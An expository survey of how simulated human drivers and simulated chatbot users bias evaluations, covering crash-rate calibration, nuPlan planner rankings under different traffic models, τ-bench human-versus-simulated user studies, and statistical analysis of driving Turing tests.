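Repetition would not help an evaluator who matched only the total crash rate. In the original table, leaving distraction at half its real level and doubling misjudged gaps also gives 3.0 crashes per million miles. Suppose an automated vehicle would avoid half the crashes caused by distracted drivers and 90% of those caused by misjudged gaps. It would have 1.1 crashes per million miles in real traffic but 0.7 in this simulator. The estimate for the vehicle would be more than a third too low, even though the total for human drivers is right. The evaluator could find the mistake by comparing crash types, since the simulator would have 1.0 rear-end crashes per million miles instead of 1.7. But if there are more kinds of error than crash types, several combinations of errors can fit the crash types equally well, so an evaluator should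 check the errors directly against studies of how often drivers look away.

Liu and colleagues report 2.93 crashes per million miles in their calibrated simulation, compared with 3.00 in real traffic. The mix of crash types and locations was similar to that in Ann Arbor. As with NeuralNDE, the agreement largely results from the fitting.

The target crash rate is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues simulated Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts, but took the crash rate from public roads. Crash rates vary between places, and the rate per mile at the roundabout that NeuralNDE reproduces is about 65 times the Michigan figure. Police reports are also incomplete. Li, Cao and colleagues estimate that they miss 30–40% of minor or non-injury crashes. If every crash were minor and reports missed 40% of them, the real rate would be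 5 per million miles instead of 3. A simulator that counts every contact between two vehicles should produce more crashes than the police record.

Liu and colleagues had no real measurements to compare with Mcity's simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights. They therefore have evidence about their simulator's crashes but little about its ordinary driving in the same place, the opposite of a typical WOSAC entry. An evaluator needs both kinds of evidence, because ordinary driving determines how often a distracted driver is near someone they could hit.

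### The mix of crashes in CrashSim

Some tests need realistic crashes but not a crash rate. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents CrashSim, which turns recordings of ordinary driving into crashes and near-crashes. A model that interprets images and text picks a nearby vehicle that could plausibly create a hazard. CrashSim then retrieves a similar event from a library of reconstructed SHRP2 crashes and near-crashes, and steers the chosen vehicle along a comparable path.

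Peng and colleagues compared CrashSim's generated crashes with US crash statistics. Across five broad categories, the total variation distance was 0.093, so 9.3% of the generated crashes would have to change category to match the real mix. Across sixteen narrower types, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.078. Without the model that interprets the scene, these values rose to 0.281 and 0.185. CrashSim still produces too many lane-change crashes, because the original recordings contain many cars side by side.

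CrashSim's drivers also behave more realistically just before impact than those in two earlier generators, whose vehicles mostly accelerated into the conflict. Real drivers spent 32% of the pre-crash sequence in an emergency response such as hard braking, compared with 22% for CrashSim's drivers and 12% without the library of real events. Because the simulated drivers do less to avoid the crash, the test is somewhat harder for the vehicle being tested than the same crash would be on the road.

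nuCrash is a set of more than 4,000 scenarios built with CrashSim. When five planners were tested, the best and worst scores differed by 0.08 on the original recordings and by 0.58 on nuCrash, on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes nuCrash useful for finding weaknesses, but it cannot give a crash rate per mile because its scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur in natural traffic. A planner that fails in 10% of the scenarios might crash once in ten thousand miles or once in ten million.

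### Errors the vehicle has to survive

All these methods put human mistakes into traffic because an automated vehicle will have to handle them on the road. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in their calibrated traffic at Mcity. They gave it the exact positions of other road users, so the test excluded perception errors. Autoware still had about 3,010 crashes per million miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate.

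Several of these crashes began with someone else's mistake. In a roundabout where Autoware had priority, another driver was clearly about to enter without yielding, but Autoware did not respond until the other car was in its path. In a test-track trial that combined a real car with simulated traffic, a simulated driver ran a red light, and the real car braked but still hit the simulated vehicle. A count of at-fault collisions would leave out both crashes, although a more cautious driver might have prevented them.

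How often such mistakes happen matters as much as whether they happen. In another episode, Autoware had a green light for a left turn but stopped in the intersection and blocked traffic, because it predicted that a driver facing a red light would continue at the same speed. If simulated drivers ran red lights a hundred times as often as real drivers do, stopping like this would prevent many simulated crashes. A developer who trusted the test might then keep the behaviour, even though on real roads it would mostly obstruct other drivers.

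## Testing whether realistic counterparts change the verdict on a system

A developer can find out how much a test result depends on the simulated drivers by replacing the model that controls them and rerunning the test with the same driving systems, scenes and scoring method. If one driving system beats another with the first model but loses to it with the second, the verdict depends on which model is used.

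Researchers usually run this experiment on nuPlan, a public benchmark for planners that uses real recordings. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the benchmark, which offers a choice between log replay and traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) explains that each run lasts 15 seconds and is scored from 0 to 100 for progress, time to collision and comfort. The score drops to zero if the vehicle has an at-fault collision or leaves the drivable area.

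The replacement normally covers only the cars. *Towards learning-based planning* leaves pedestrians and cyclists unable to react, on the grounds that they are often uncooperative and hard to model. The experiments below therefore show little about how a planner deals with pedestrians and cyclists.

### How replayed and rule-based traffic bias the score

Replayed cars never yield to the planner, but they can still help planners that copy the recorded driver. Suppose an oncoming driver slowed to let the recorded car turn left. In the replay, the oncoming car slows at the same moment whatever the planner does. A planner that turns when the recorded driver did has an open gap, but the gap may be closing if the planner waits two seconds longer.

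Planners trained by imitation score better in replayed traffic than among IDM cars. *CaRL* (2025), which introduces a planner trained by reinforcement learning, reports that imitation planners score 85 to 90 with log replay but have difficulty adapting to IDM cars. In the results that Hagedorn and colleagues compile, the imitation planner Diffusion Planner scores 90 with log replay and 83 with IDM. PDM-Closed, a planner built from hand-written rules, scores 93 with both.

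The bias of IDM traffic comes from its formula, which sets a car's acceleration:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

In the formula, v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, a is its maximum acceleration, δ is a fixed exponent, s is the gap to the car ahead in the same lane, and s\* is the gap the driver wants. The formula does not represent cars in the next lane.

A car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is travelling at 10 metres per second, with a target speed of 15, a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, an exponent of 4 and a desired gap of 17 metres. The car ahead is 60 metres away, and the vehicle under test is signalling to move in from the next lane. The IDM formula does not include vehicles in other lanes, so the car accelerates at 0.7 metres per second squared. Once the vehicle under test is in the lane, 5 metres ahead and moving at the same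 speed, the formula gives a deceleration of 10.8 metres per second squared, which is harder than the full emergency braking in Waymo's model of an attentive driver.

IDM traffic can therefore be too easy or too hard, depending on the manoeuvre. Hagedorn and colleagues find that it often leaves large gaps and yields early, which helps a planner that follows other cars. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows an IDM car at a junction that keeps to its lane centre and cuts across the path of the vehicle under test, where a person would have steered slightly around it.

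These errors can cancel out in an average, which then hides the traffic's effect on a planner. Hagedorn and colleagues replaced IDM traffic with the learned simulator SMART. The simplest planner in their comparison, which drives by the IDM formula, averaged 77 in both kinds of traffic. With SMART, its score rose by 9 points in lane changes and 12 at pick-up and drop-off areas, but fell by 12 when stopping behind another car and 16 near groups of vehicles.

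### The nuPlan-R experiment

nuPlan-R replaces the IDM cars with a learned model that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into trajectories for several cars. Peng and colleagues tested eight planners in both kinds of traffic. One of their two test sets, Test14-hard, has 20 difficult scenes for each of 14 types of situation. Its creators chose the scenes in which PDM-Closed had scored lowest, so the set is unfavourable to that planner from the start.

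| Planner | Type | Score with IDM | Rank | Score with learned traffic | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learning | 76.07 | 1 | 67.44 | 3 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 | 2 | 67.33 | 4 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Imitation | 68.83 | 3 | 75.70 | 1 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.26 | 4 | 57.49 | 5 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 60.34 | 5 | 73.41 | 2 |
| RasterModel | Imitation | 52.44 | 6 | 51.12 | 7 |
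| UrbanDriver | Imitation | 49.06 | 7 | 55.71 | 6 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 42.80 | 8 | 46.13 | 8 |

PDM-Closed leads Diffusion-Planner by more than six points with IDM traffic but trails it by more than eight with learned traffic. A developer choosing between the two would pick a different one depending on the traffic.

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how much the whole order changed:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

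Here n is the number of planners and d is the difference between a planner's two ranks. From top to bottom, the differences are 2, 2, 2, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 24. With eight planners, ρ is 1 − 144/504, or 0.71. A value of 1 means an identical order, and −1 means a complete reversal. Six of the 28 pairs of planners are in the opposite order in the second ranking.

Most of the agreement behind the correlation of 0.71 comes from the weaker planners, which nobody would choose in either kind of traffic. The best planner in IDM traffic came third in learned traffic. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences between planners. On the other test set, a random selection of scenes, all eight planners keep their order and ρ is exactly 1, but PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion-Planner shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.2. An evaluator should therefore report the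 scores alongside the correlation.

The reversal is also weaker evidence about safety than it appears from the scores. Peng and colleagues report a success rate, the share of scenes without a major failure such as a severe collision, leaving the road or making almost no progress. With learned traffic on the hard set, the rate is 84.2% for Diffusion-Planner, 80.9% for PDM-Closed and 79.4% for PlanTF. The gap between the first two is about nine scenes. PlanTF fails slightly more often than PDM-Closed, although its overall score is six points higher. Peng and colleagues give no success rates for IDM traffic, so it is unclear whether changing the traffic also reversed the planners' ranking by success rate.

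### Two learned models that disagree

Hagedorn and colleagues ran 13 planners on the same hard set, with SMART controlling the traffic. Six of these planners also appear in nuPlan-R in the same form. The two teams' scores for these six differ by less than 1.5 points with IDM traffic, but by up to 15 points with learned traffic.

| Planner | IDM, nuPlan-R | IDM, Hagedorn | Learned, nuPlan-R | Learned, Hagedorn |
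|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75 | 76 | 67 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 76 | 67 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | 69 | 68 | 76 | 63 |
| PlanTF | 60 | 59 | 73 | 58 |
| IDM | 62 | 62 | 57 | 55 |
| GC-PGP | 43 | 43 | 46 | 41 |

In SMART's traffic, PDM-Closed stays 11 points ahead of Diffusion Planner, and the reversal seen in nuPlan-R does not occur. Across all 13 planners, the rank correlation between IDM and SMART traffic on this set is 0.98, so the order hardly changes. For the six shared planners, the rank correlation between the two learned traffic models is only 0.49. Both teams have measurements to support their claim that their traffic is more realistic than IDM, but they would give a developer opposite advice on choosing between PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner.

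One difference is how much of the traffic the learned model controls. In nuPlan-R, it moves only the cars most likely to interact with the vehicle under test. Peng and colleagues select these cars by distance, relative speed and heading. The rest of the traffic repeats its logged movements, which could favour imitation planners, as log replay normally does.

Both teams also tested a car that replays the recorded human trajectory without reacting to anything. On the hard set, its score rises from 69 to 86 when nuPlan-R's learned traffic replaces IDM, but falls from 69 to 64 when SMART does. The rise suggests that cars in nuPlan-R stay close to what they did in the recording, but it could equally be a sign of realism, since good simulated drivers should also leave room for a car that drives as a person did. Running nuPlan-R again with the learned model controlling every car would help separate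 the two explanations.

In SMART's traffic, a planner meets unusual drivers much less often than it would on the road, because Hagedorn and colleagues always use the model's most probable movement. They do this so that each scene has the same outcome every time. At the gap where 70% of drivers wait and 30% go, every simulated driver would wait. Repeating each scene with random draws from the model would take more computation but would test the planner against a wider range of behaviour.

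Hagedorn and colleagues also tested lane changes at three traffic densities, with ten scenes at each. At the highest density, CaRL, the best planner on the hard set, scored 66 with IDM traffic but 29 with SMART. The simple IDM planner fell only from 63 to 53 and came first. Rule-based planners often stayed in their lane when there was no safe gap, which is sensible if the alternative is to force their way in. With ten scenes, one complete failure can lower a planner's score by up to ten points, so the exact order means little, but a fall of 37 points is hard to attribute to chance.

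### Five planners in eight kinds of traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in May 2026, varies the traffic more widely. It tests five planners in eight kinds of traffic, using 1,000 random scenes and 1,000 highly interactive ones from Waymo's recordings. The first three kinds are IDM, log replay and SMART, and the fourth consists of copies of a policy trained by self-play. Three more come from a separate self-play network that drives aggressively, normally or cautiously depending on the reward weights it receives as input. The eighth mixes these three styles.

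A planner gets zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its destination. Otherwise, its score depends on comfort and on how well it keeps to its lane. The results for three of the planners on the random scenes are:

| Traffic | PDM-Closed | Self-play policy | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 63.9 | 58.1 | 48.1 |
| Log replay | 56.9 | 53.4 | 50.1 |
| SMART | 61.1 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
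| Self-play copies | 67.1 | 64.6 | 48.5 |
| Aggressive | 55.4 | 58.0 | 41.7 |
| Normal | 53.6 | 55.3 | 38.9 |
| Cautious | 47.7 | 52.3 | 32.9 |
| Mixed | 51.6 | 55.4 | 36.6 |

PDM-Closed beats the self-play policy in the first four kinds of traffic and loses to it in the other four. SMART, an imitation-learned model used here as a planner, gets its best score in replayed traffic, while the other two planners do worse in replayed traffic than in IDM traffic. This is further evidence that log replay favours planners trained by imitation.

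The lowest scores come from cautious traffic, where slow cars that keep yielding can block the planner from reaching its destination. PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes, suffers most from this. These low scores therefore mainly reflect poor progress, so a safety evaluator would need to look at the collision rate separately.

After long training, the self-play policy almost never causes a collision when copies of itself drive the other cars in the interactive scenes. Against IDM cars, it causes collisions at least ten times as often, and this did not steadily improve over 100 billion simulated steps of training. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy has overfitted to its training partners, a known risk of self-play. A developer who tested the policy only against copies of itself would miss this problem.

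Part of the difference in overall scores arises because copies of the self-play policy are easier to drive among than IDM cars. On the interactive scenes, the self-play policy scores 59.5 among its own copies and 45.1 among IDM cars, but the IDM planner, PDM-Closed and SMART also lose five or six points from the same change in traffic. Only the remaining eight or nine points of the drop are specific to the self-play policy.

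A good result can also hold up across different kinds of traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues built a planner that uses PDM-Closed and switches to the self-play policy when none of PDM-Closed's options is acceptable. It has the highest score in 15 of the 16 combinations of traffic and scene set. This is stronger evidence than a high score in one kind of traffic, but after switching, the planner chooses among the self-play policy's possible actions with the same formula the benchmark uses for scoring. This gives it an advantage over planners that don't use the formula. The benchmark also doesn't include traffic lights or stop signs yet.

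### What a changed ranking leaves open

These experiments show that the choice of simulated traffic affects how planners rank, but not which ranking is right. All three teams compare one simulation with another, so we can't tell from their results whether PDM-Closed or Diffusion Planner would have fewer conflicts on a real street. Hagedorn and colleagues argue for SMART on the premise that it reproduces real traffic better than IDM, which they support with the Waymo challenge's realism score. The case for nuPlan-R has a similar basis. Since the two traffic models lead to different rankings, being more realistic than IDM by such measures is not enough to establish which ranking is right.

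The scoring formula may also contribute to the changes. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues point out in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) that some benchmarks give credit for staying close to the recorded human trajectory. The more the simulated traffic reacts, the less suitable that trajectory becomes, but a planner that sensibly departs from it still loses points. Across 150 scenes, their own planner differed from the recorded human driving by an average of 0.04 percentage points on 16 rules about safety and traffic law, but was 10.1 points worse on two rules that measure closeness to the recording.

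Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the results of both Hagedorn and Peng, but they have not tested that, since they used a different simulator and a different set of rules. nuPlan's own score consists mainly of collisions, progress and comfort, so the effect there may be small. An average near zero can also hide real faults. Their planner's compliance was 2.3 points lower for speed limits and 2.1 points lower for staying on drivable surfaces. Still, an evaluator should remove any term that rewards closeness to the log before changing the traffic. Otherwise, a planner's rank may change because of how closely it resembles one driver rather than how it responds to the new traffic.

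The next step is to examine the scenes where two planners swapped places in the ranking. If PDM-Closed fails because a simulated driver refuses to let it merge, the evaluator can check how often real drivers refuse in similar conditions. If it fails because a simulated car drives through it, the simulator is at fault. Reviewing a few dozen such cases can reveal more about why the ranking reversed than calculating another correlation, although only results from real traffic can confirm the explanation.

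### Simulated and real users of conversational assistants

Comparing simulated partners with real ones is much easier for conversational assistants than for automated vehicles. Developers test an assistant by using a second language model to simulate the customer, much as a simulated driver controls the oncoming car in a driving simulation. Replacing that model with a person takes minutes per conversation and puts nobody in danger.

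Two studies from 2026 made this replacement on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service assistants. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and the assistant must look up and change records while following company rules. An automatic check then compares the final records with the expected ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the same assistant with 451 people and 31 simulated users on 165 airline and retail tasks. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. Its failure rate was 36.4% with people but as low as 22.2% in simulation.

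The simulated users made the assistant's work easier. GPT-4o, one of the models that played the customer, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% for people. In the air purifier task, GPT-4o supplied everything the assistant needed and finished in three turns, while a person who gave the same information in fragments took eight. IDM traffic similarly makes the tested system's task easier when it leaves large gaps and yields early.

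The errors do not always run in one direction, however. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks on which the assistant had never succeeded with simulated users to tasks on which it always had. By design, the average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, which looks like close agreement. Seshadri and colleagues then measured the gap at each level of difficulty:

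calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The result was 15.1 percentage points, about three times the difference between the averages. On the hardest tasks, where the assistant never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

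Chance probably explains some of the first gap. The simulated rates come from five runs per task, and a task that failed all five might succeed in other runs. But the 60% tasks fell well below the average of about 50%, whereas chance would tend to move them towards it. The individual figures are rough because there were three tasks at each level.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of failed conversations with simulated users and the user alone for 40.0%. In failed conversations with people, the shares were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too much effort on the assistant's execution of clear requests and too little on helping people who misunderstand or leave something out.

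The error depended on who took part. Among Americans, the calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%). A simulated user can therefore be a reasonable substitute for one group and a poor one for another, so the choice of human reference matters here too.

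Medical advice is a more extreme case. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group without the models. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

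Zhou and colleagues also scored how closely each simulated user behaved like a person. Their main table lists 16 simulated users with four measures of behaviour and a calibration error like the one above. The more human-like ones tended to give more accurate results, with a rank correlation of 0.49 between average similarity to people and accuracy of outcome. But this comes mostly from the five least human-like models, which were also inaccurate. Among the other eleven, the correlation is about −0.25. GPT-5.1 was one of the three most human-like but had the largest calibration error of the eleven (0.172), while GPT-4o was ninth in similarity and had the smallest (0.096). Many of the differences between these errors are within the margin of uncertainty, so the negative sign means little. The similarity score could be used to identify poor simulated users, but not to pick the most accurate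 of the rest.

Making a simulated user more human-like in some respects can make its results worse. Zhou and colleagues instructed one model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The model became less polite, as intended, but its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Newer models may not solve the problem, because more capable models outside the GPT family were not reliably better at simulating users.

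The people in both τ-bench studies followed written instructions and had no real purchase to return. Real customers may be less patient or care more about the outcome. Both studies also tested only one assistant with people. They measured how much that assistant's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with people, but not whether simulated users would rank several assistants in the same order as people would, which is the question the planner experiments raise. As a practical check, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing all the assistants with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

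## Running a driving Turing test

A realism score is calculated by formula, so it can penalise differences that nobody on the road would notice and overlook obvious ones. In a driving Turing test, people compare the machine's driving with a human's, and the machine passes if they cannot tell the two apart. The name comes from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether people could tell a machine from a human in conversation. Researchers use driving versions to test both automated vehicles and simulated traffic.

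### Where the judge sits

Passengers feel every change of speed and direction but learn little about how the vehicle affects other drivers. Cascetta, Cartenì and Di Francesco (2022), in *Do autonomous vehicles drive like humans?*, report interviews with 546 passengers in Italy. The passengers rode in Level 2 cars, in which software can steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. They could not see the driver, and interviewers asked them whether the human or the software had performed an action such as braking, accelerating or keeping in lane. In most conditions, their answers were statistically no better than guessing. The exceptions were moderate braking and lane keeping at over 100 km/h and in heavy congestion, where 62–69% of answers were correct.

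*Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022) describes a similar test with 69 passengers, who sat in the back behind a curtain. They detected the machine more often than chance would predict, but their answers were at chance level when a human was driving.

A simulator can also put people in the passenger's position. Acerbo (2026), in *[Paper] Is this the real driver, or is it just a robot?*, describes a test with 40 people on a moving platform. One controller had learned from human driving, and the other was a standard one that repeatedly computes the best path over a short period ahead. Participants could barely tell the first from a human, but they spotted the standard controller almost every time. Both kept the car in its lane, but participants could recognize the standard controller by its position within the lane and small variations in its speed.

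*Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator study in Leeds in which 24 people rated the comfort and naturalness of three automated drives. They were not asked who was driving. Two drives were replays of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third came from a neural network trained on ten people's driving. Despite that training, the network tended to be rated less natural and less comfortable than either replay. The odds of a higher naturalness rating were 5.0 times as great for the defensive replay as for the network, and 2.6 times as great for the aggressive replay. For comfort, the ratios were 7.2 and 1.8.

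Video makes it easy to recruit many judges, although they feel no motion and cannot provoke a response. Woo and Ahn (2024), in *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, recorded a car cutting in front of another in a driving simulator. A human or one of three driver models controlled the car, and 92 people watched four clips of each driver. They judged the human to be human in only 69% of cases. They judged the models to be human in 74% of cases for one optimised in advance, 63% for one based on game theory and 35% for one that followed simple rules.

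Expert judges may notice more than non-experts. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Imitating Human Race Driver Behavior* (2020), experts watched sets of ten human and ten simulated racing clips, with no time limit. Guessing would misclassify 50% of clips on average. The experts misclassified 42% when the best imitation model had produced the simulated clips, and 22% and 24% when two simpler models had.

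Pedestrians see the vehicle from outside, as will most people who encounter it. Bazilinskyy, Sakuma and de Winter (2021), in *What driving style makes pedestrians think a passing vehicle is driving automatically?*, tested 24 Nissan employees and interns beside a test track. A prototype car drove past in one of five cornering styles or approached a zebra crossing in one of four braking styles. Each person saw every style twice and rated it each time on a five-point scale from automated to manual. For six of the nine styles, the table shows how many of the 48 ratings fell on each side of the midpoint.

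| Driving style | Judged manual | Judged automated |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a human's path through the curves | 32 | 9 |
| Programmed "human" path that cut the curves | 12 | 21 |
| Programmed path near the lane centre | 18 | 19 |
| Braking by a human driver | 19 | 21 |
| Programmed steady braking | 18 | 21 |
| Programmed sudden stop | 20 | 22 |

The researchers based the programmed "human" path on their idea of how people drive, but pedestrians more often took it for automation. Evaluators should therefore use real drivers as the comparison. Pedestrians were almost evenly divided on whether the braking styles were human or automated, even when a person was braking.

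A driver who shares the road with the vehicle can test it by closing a gap or refusing to yield. Researchers usually arrange this with two linked simulators. Woo and Ahn began such a study with their four drivers. Early participants judged the human to be human in 75% of cases, the optimised and game-theory models in 62.5% each, and the rule-based model in 12.5%. These percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so they could come from as few as eight judgements per driver. Woo and Ahn suggest using video to screen out obviously artificial models before testing the rest with interacting drivers.

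### Blinding, questions and scenarios

Judges must not learn who is driving from anything except the driving. In the Nissan study, a safety driver always sat behind the wheel with both hands low and out of sight, and kept the same posture and expression. In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues separated two simulators with a curtain and decided who would control the second one only after the participants had sat down. They call the test double-blind, but describe hiding the controller's identity only from the judge. Ideally, the experimenter who speaks to the judge should not know who is in control either. The human driver can't be blinded, and may drive more carefully than usual if they know what the judge is doing.

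The wording of the question also affects what a study measures. Peng, Merat and colleagues defined natural driving as the style "closest to your own driving". People who sought excitement rated the aggressive replay about as natural as the defensive one, while others found it less natural. Such ratings measure similarity to the judge's own driving rather than to drivers in general. Dong and colleagues asked judges directly whether a human or a machine was driving, then asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

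*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) used a realism scale for videos of vehicles and pedestrians avoiding collisions. The researchers excluded seven of 51 participants for inattention or biased rating patterns. The remaining 44 agreed well with one another, but excluding people for their rating patterns can itself increase agreement. The evaluator should set the exclusion rules before collecting data and also report the result with everyone included.

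The curtained-car study offered a "not sure" option, which separates judges who can't tell from those who are confident and wrong, but complicates scoring. If judges are right on 30 of 100 trips, wrong on 20 and unsure on 50, they are right on 60% of the trips they decide but only 30% of all trips. If the unsure judges had guessed at random, the expected accuracy over all trips would be 55%. An evaluator who chose among these figures after seeing them could report the same result as detection or as failure to detect.

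Judges also differ in how readily they answer "machine". Someone who always gives that answer would identify every machine correctly without being able to tell machines from humans. Suppose instead that passengers answer "machine" on 65% of a machine's trips and 50% of a human's. Their accuracy is above chance for the machine and at chance for the human, the pattern reported in *Towards human-compatible autonomous car*. They can still tell the two apart to some extent, because they answer "machine" more often when a machine is driving.

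Scenarios should include situations in which a machine might behave differently from a human, because almost any competent controller could pass on an empty straight road. But arranging an encounter can introduce faults. In the linked-simulator study analysed below, the researchers made a merging car enter the slip road unusually fast so that it would meet the participant on time, and 12 of 30 participants commented on its speed. Trial runs can reveal such problems. The human driver should also start from the same position and speed as the model, so that participants can't identify the model from the set-up.

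### A worked example with 156 judgements

*Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol* (Tang, Zillmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a driver model from the European project i4Driving. The model is meant to provide realistic traffic for testing automated vehicles, so it includes limited attention, perception errors and delays. *Can observers tell human driving from modelled driving?* (Digital Mobility Lab, 2025) describes another experiment from the project, in which observers try to identify real driving traces.

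In the Munich study, thirty people drove in one simulator while either the model or a human confederate controlled another car. The two cars met in three motorway situations: merging from a slip road, overtaking a truck and swapping lanes before a fork. Each participant encountered both kinds of driver in each situation, with three repetitions, and then rated from 1 to 7 how realistic the other car's behaviour was compared with a human driver's.

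Participants believed that computers controlled all the cars, so nobody judged whether a driver was a human or a machine. Tang and colleagues inferred those judgements from the realism ratings, counting 1 to 3 as "model" and 5 to 7 as "human" and dropping the 4s. Of the remaining 156 judgements, 105 (67.3%) were correct. They concluded that participants could not reliably distinguish the model from the human.

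The published table needs correcting before anyone calculates from it. Its columns, labelled as the true driver, add up to 48 judgements of the model and 108 of the human. But 30 people in three situations can give at most 90 ratings of each. The row totals are 77 and 79, which fit the design and leave 13 and 11 ratings of 4. Those add up to exactly the 24 missing from the 180 ratings. The labels for the true driver and the response are therefore probably swapped, and the table should read:

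| Who was driving | Judged "model" | Judged "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 37 | 40 | 77 |
| Human | 11 | 68 | 79 |

Tang and colleagues write that participants judged the human unrealistic 40 times. In the corrected table this happened 11 times, and 40 is the number of times the model passed as human. Overall accuracy is the same either way.

If everyone were guessing, the expected number of correct answers out of 156 would be 78, with a standard deviation of √(156 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 6.2. The observed 105 is 4.3 standard deviations higher. An exact two-sided binomial test gives a probability of about 0.00002 for a result at least this far from 78, so guessing is not a plausible explanation if the judgements are independent.

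Accuracy mixes the ability to tell drivers apart with a preference for one answer. Signal detection theory separates them with the sensitivity index:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of the model's drives that participants judged "model", and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of the human's drives that they judged "model". z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If people answer the same way whoever is driving, d′ is 0.

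In the corrected table, H is 37/77, or 0.481, and F is 11/79, or 0.139. Their z values are −0.05 and −1.08, so d′ is 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5, again assuming independence. With the printed labels, d′ would be 1.07, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction. A d′ of 1.03 means a judge with no preference for either answer would be right about 70% of the time.

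The judgements are not fully independent, because 30 people gave an average of 5.2 each. If some people are much better judges than others, 156 answers contain less information than answers from 156 different people. A standard correction divides the number of judgements by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between the correctness of one person's answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.84 and the 156 judgements count as about 85 independent ones. The result is 3.2 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 0.001. It would stay significant at the 5% level unless the correlation exceeded roughly 0.9, which would require nearly everyone to be either almost always right or almost always wrong. An evaluator with the raw data could avoid assuming a correlation by calculating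 each participant's hit rate minus false-alarm rate and testing whether the average is above zero.

Tang and colleagues also found the model less realistic than the human (p < 0.001) in their own analysis of the full ratings, which allows for repeated measurements. Their conclusion is defensible only if "reliably" means that a single judgement is usually right, since about one in three was wrong. It does not mean that people could not tell the difference.

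In Woo and Ahn's video study, observers judged the human driver to be human 69% of the time and the rule-based model to be human 35% of the time, which gives an accuracy of 67% when both kinds of clip are equally common. The d′ is 0.88, slightly lower than for Tang's model. Woo and Ahn concluded that observers could distinguish the rule-based model from a human, whereas Tang's team drew the opposite conclusion from almost the same accuracy.

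Participants in the Munich study were partly detecting artifacts of the experiment. When they accelerated to prevent the model from merging, its car sometimes drove along the hard shoulder or vanished, and 15 people commented on this. Tang and colleagues attribute the merging failures to the model's method of finding gaps, which ignores vehicles behind, and the disappearances to technical problems. In the overtaking situation, 26 people commented on strong acceleration and speeding, which occurred because the car had to catch the truck in time. The statistics show that people noticed a difference, but not that the driver model caused all of it. The study also describes only one human confederate, so the results may partly reflect that person's driving.

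### Failing to find a difference is not equivalence

A small study can easily miss a real difference. Dong and colleagues recruited 22 volunteers for a test in which one car went straight through an intersection and the other turned left across its path. Either a human or a system based on a language model controlled the turning car. Accuracy at telling the two apart was 0.57, which Dong and colleagues describe as not meaningfully different from guessing. They call the result preliminary but also conclude that the system is already quite close to real human drivers.

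They report 44 pairs of test data, so the accuracy of 0.57 would correspond to 25 correct answers. With 44 judgements, at least 29 must be correct for a two-sided test to detect a difference at the 5% level. If their participants had been as good at telling the drivers apart as those in Munich, the study would still have missed the difference about one time in three. Repeated judgements by the same people would make a miss more likely.

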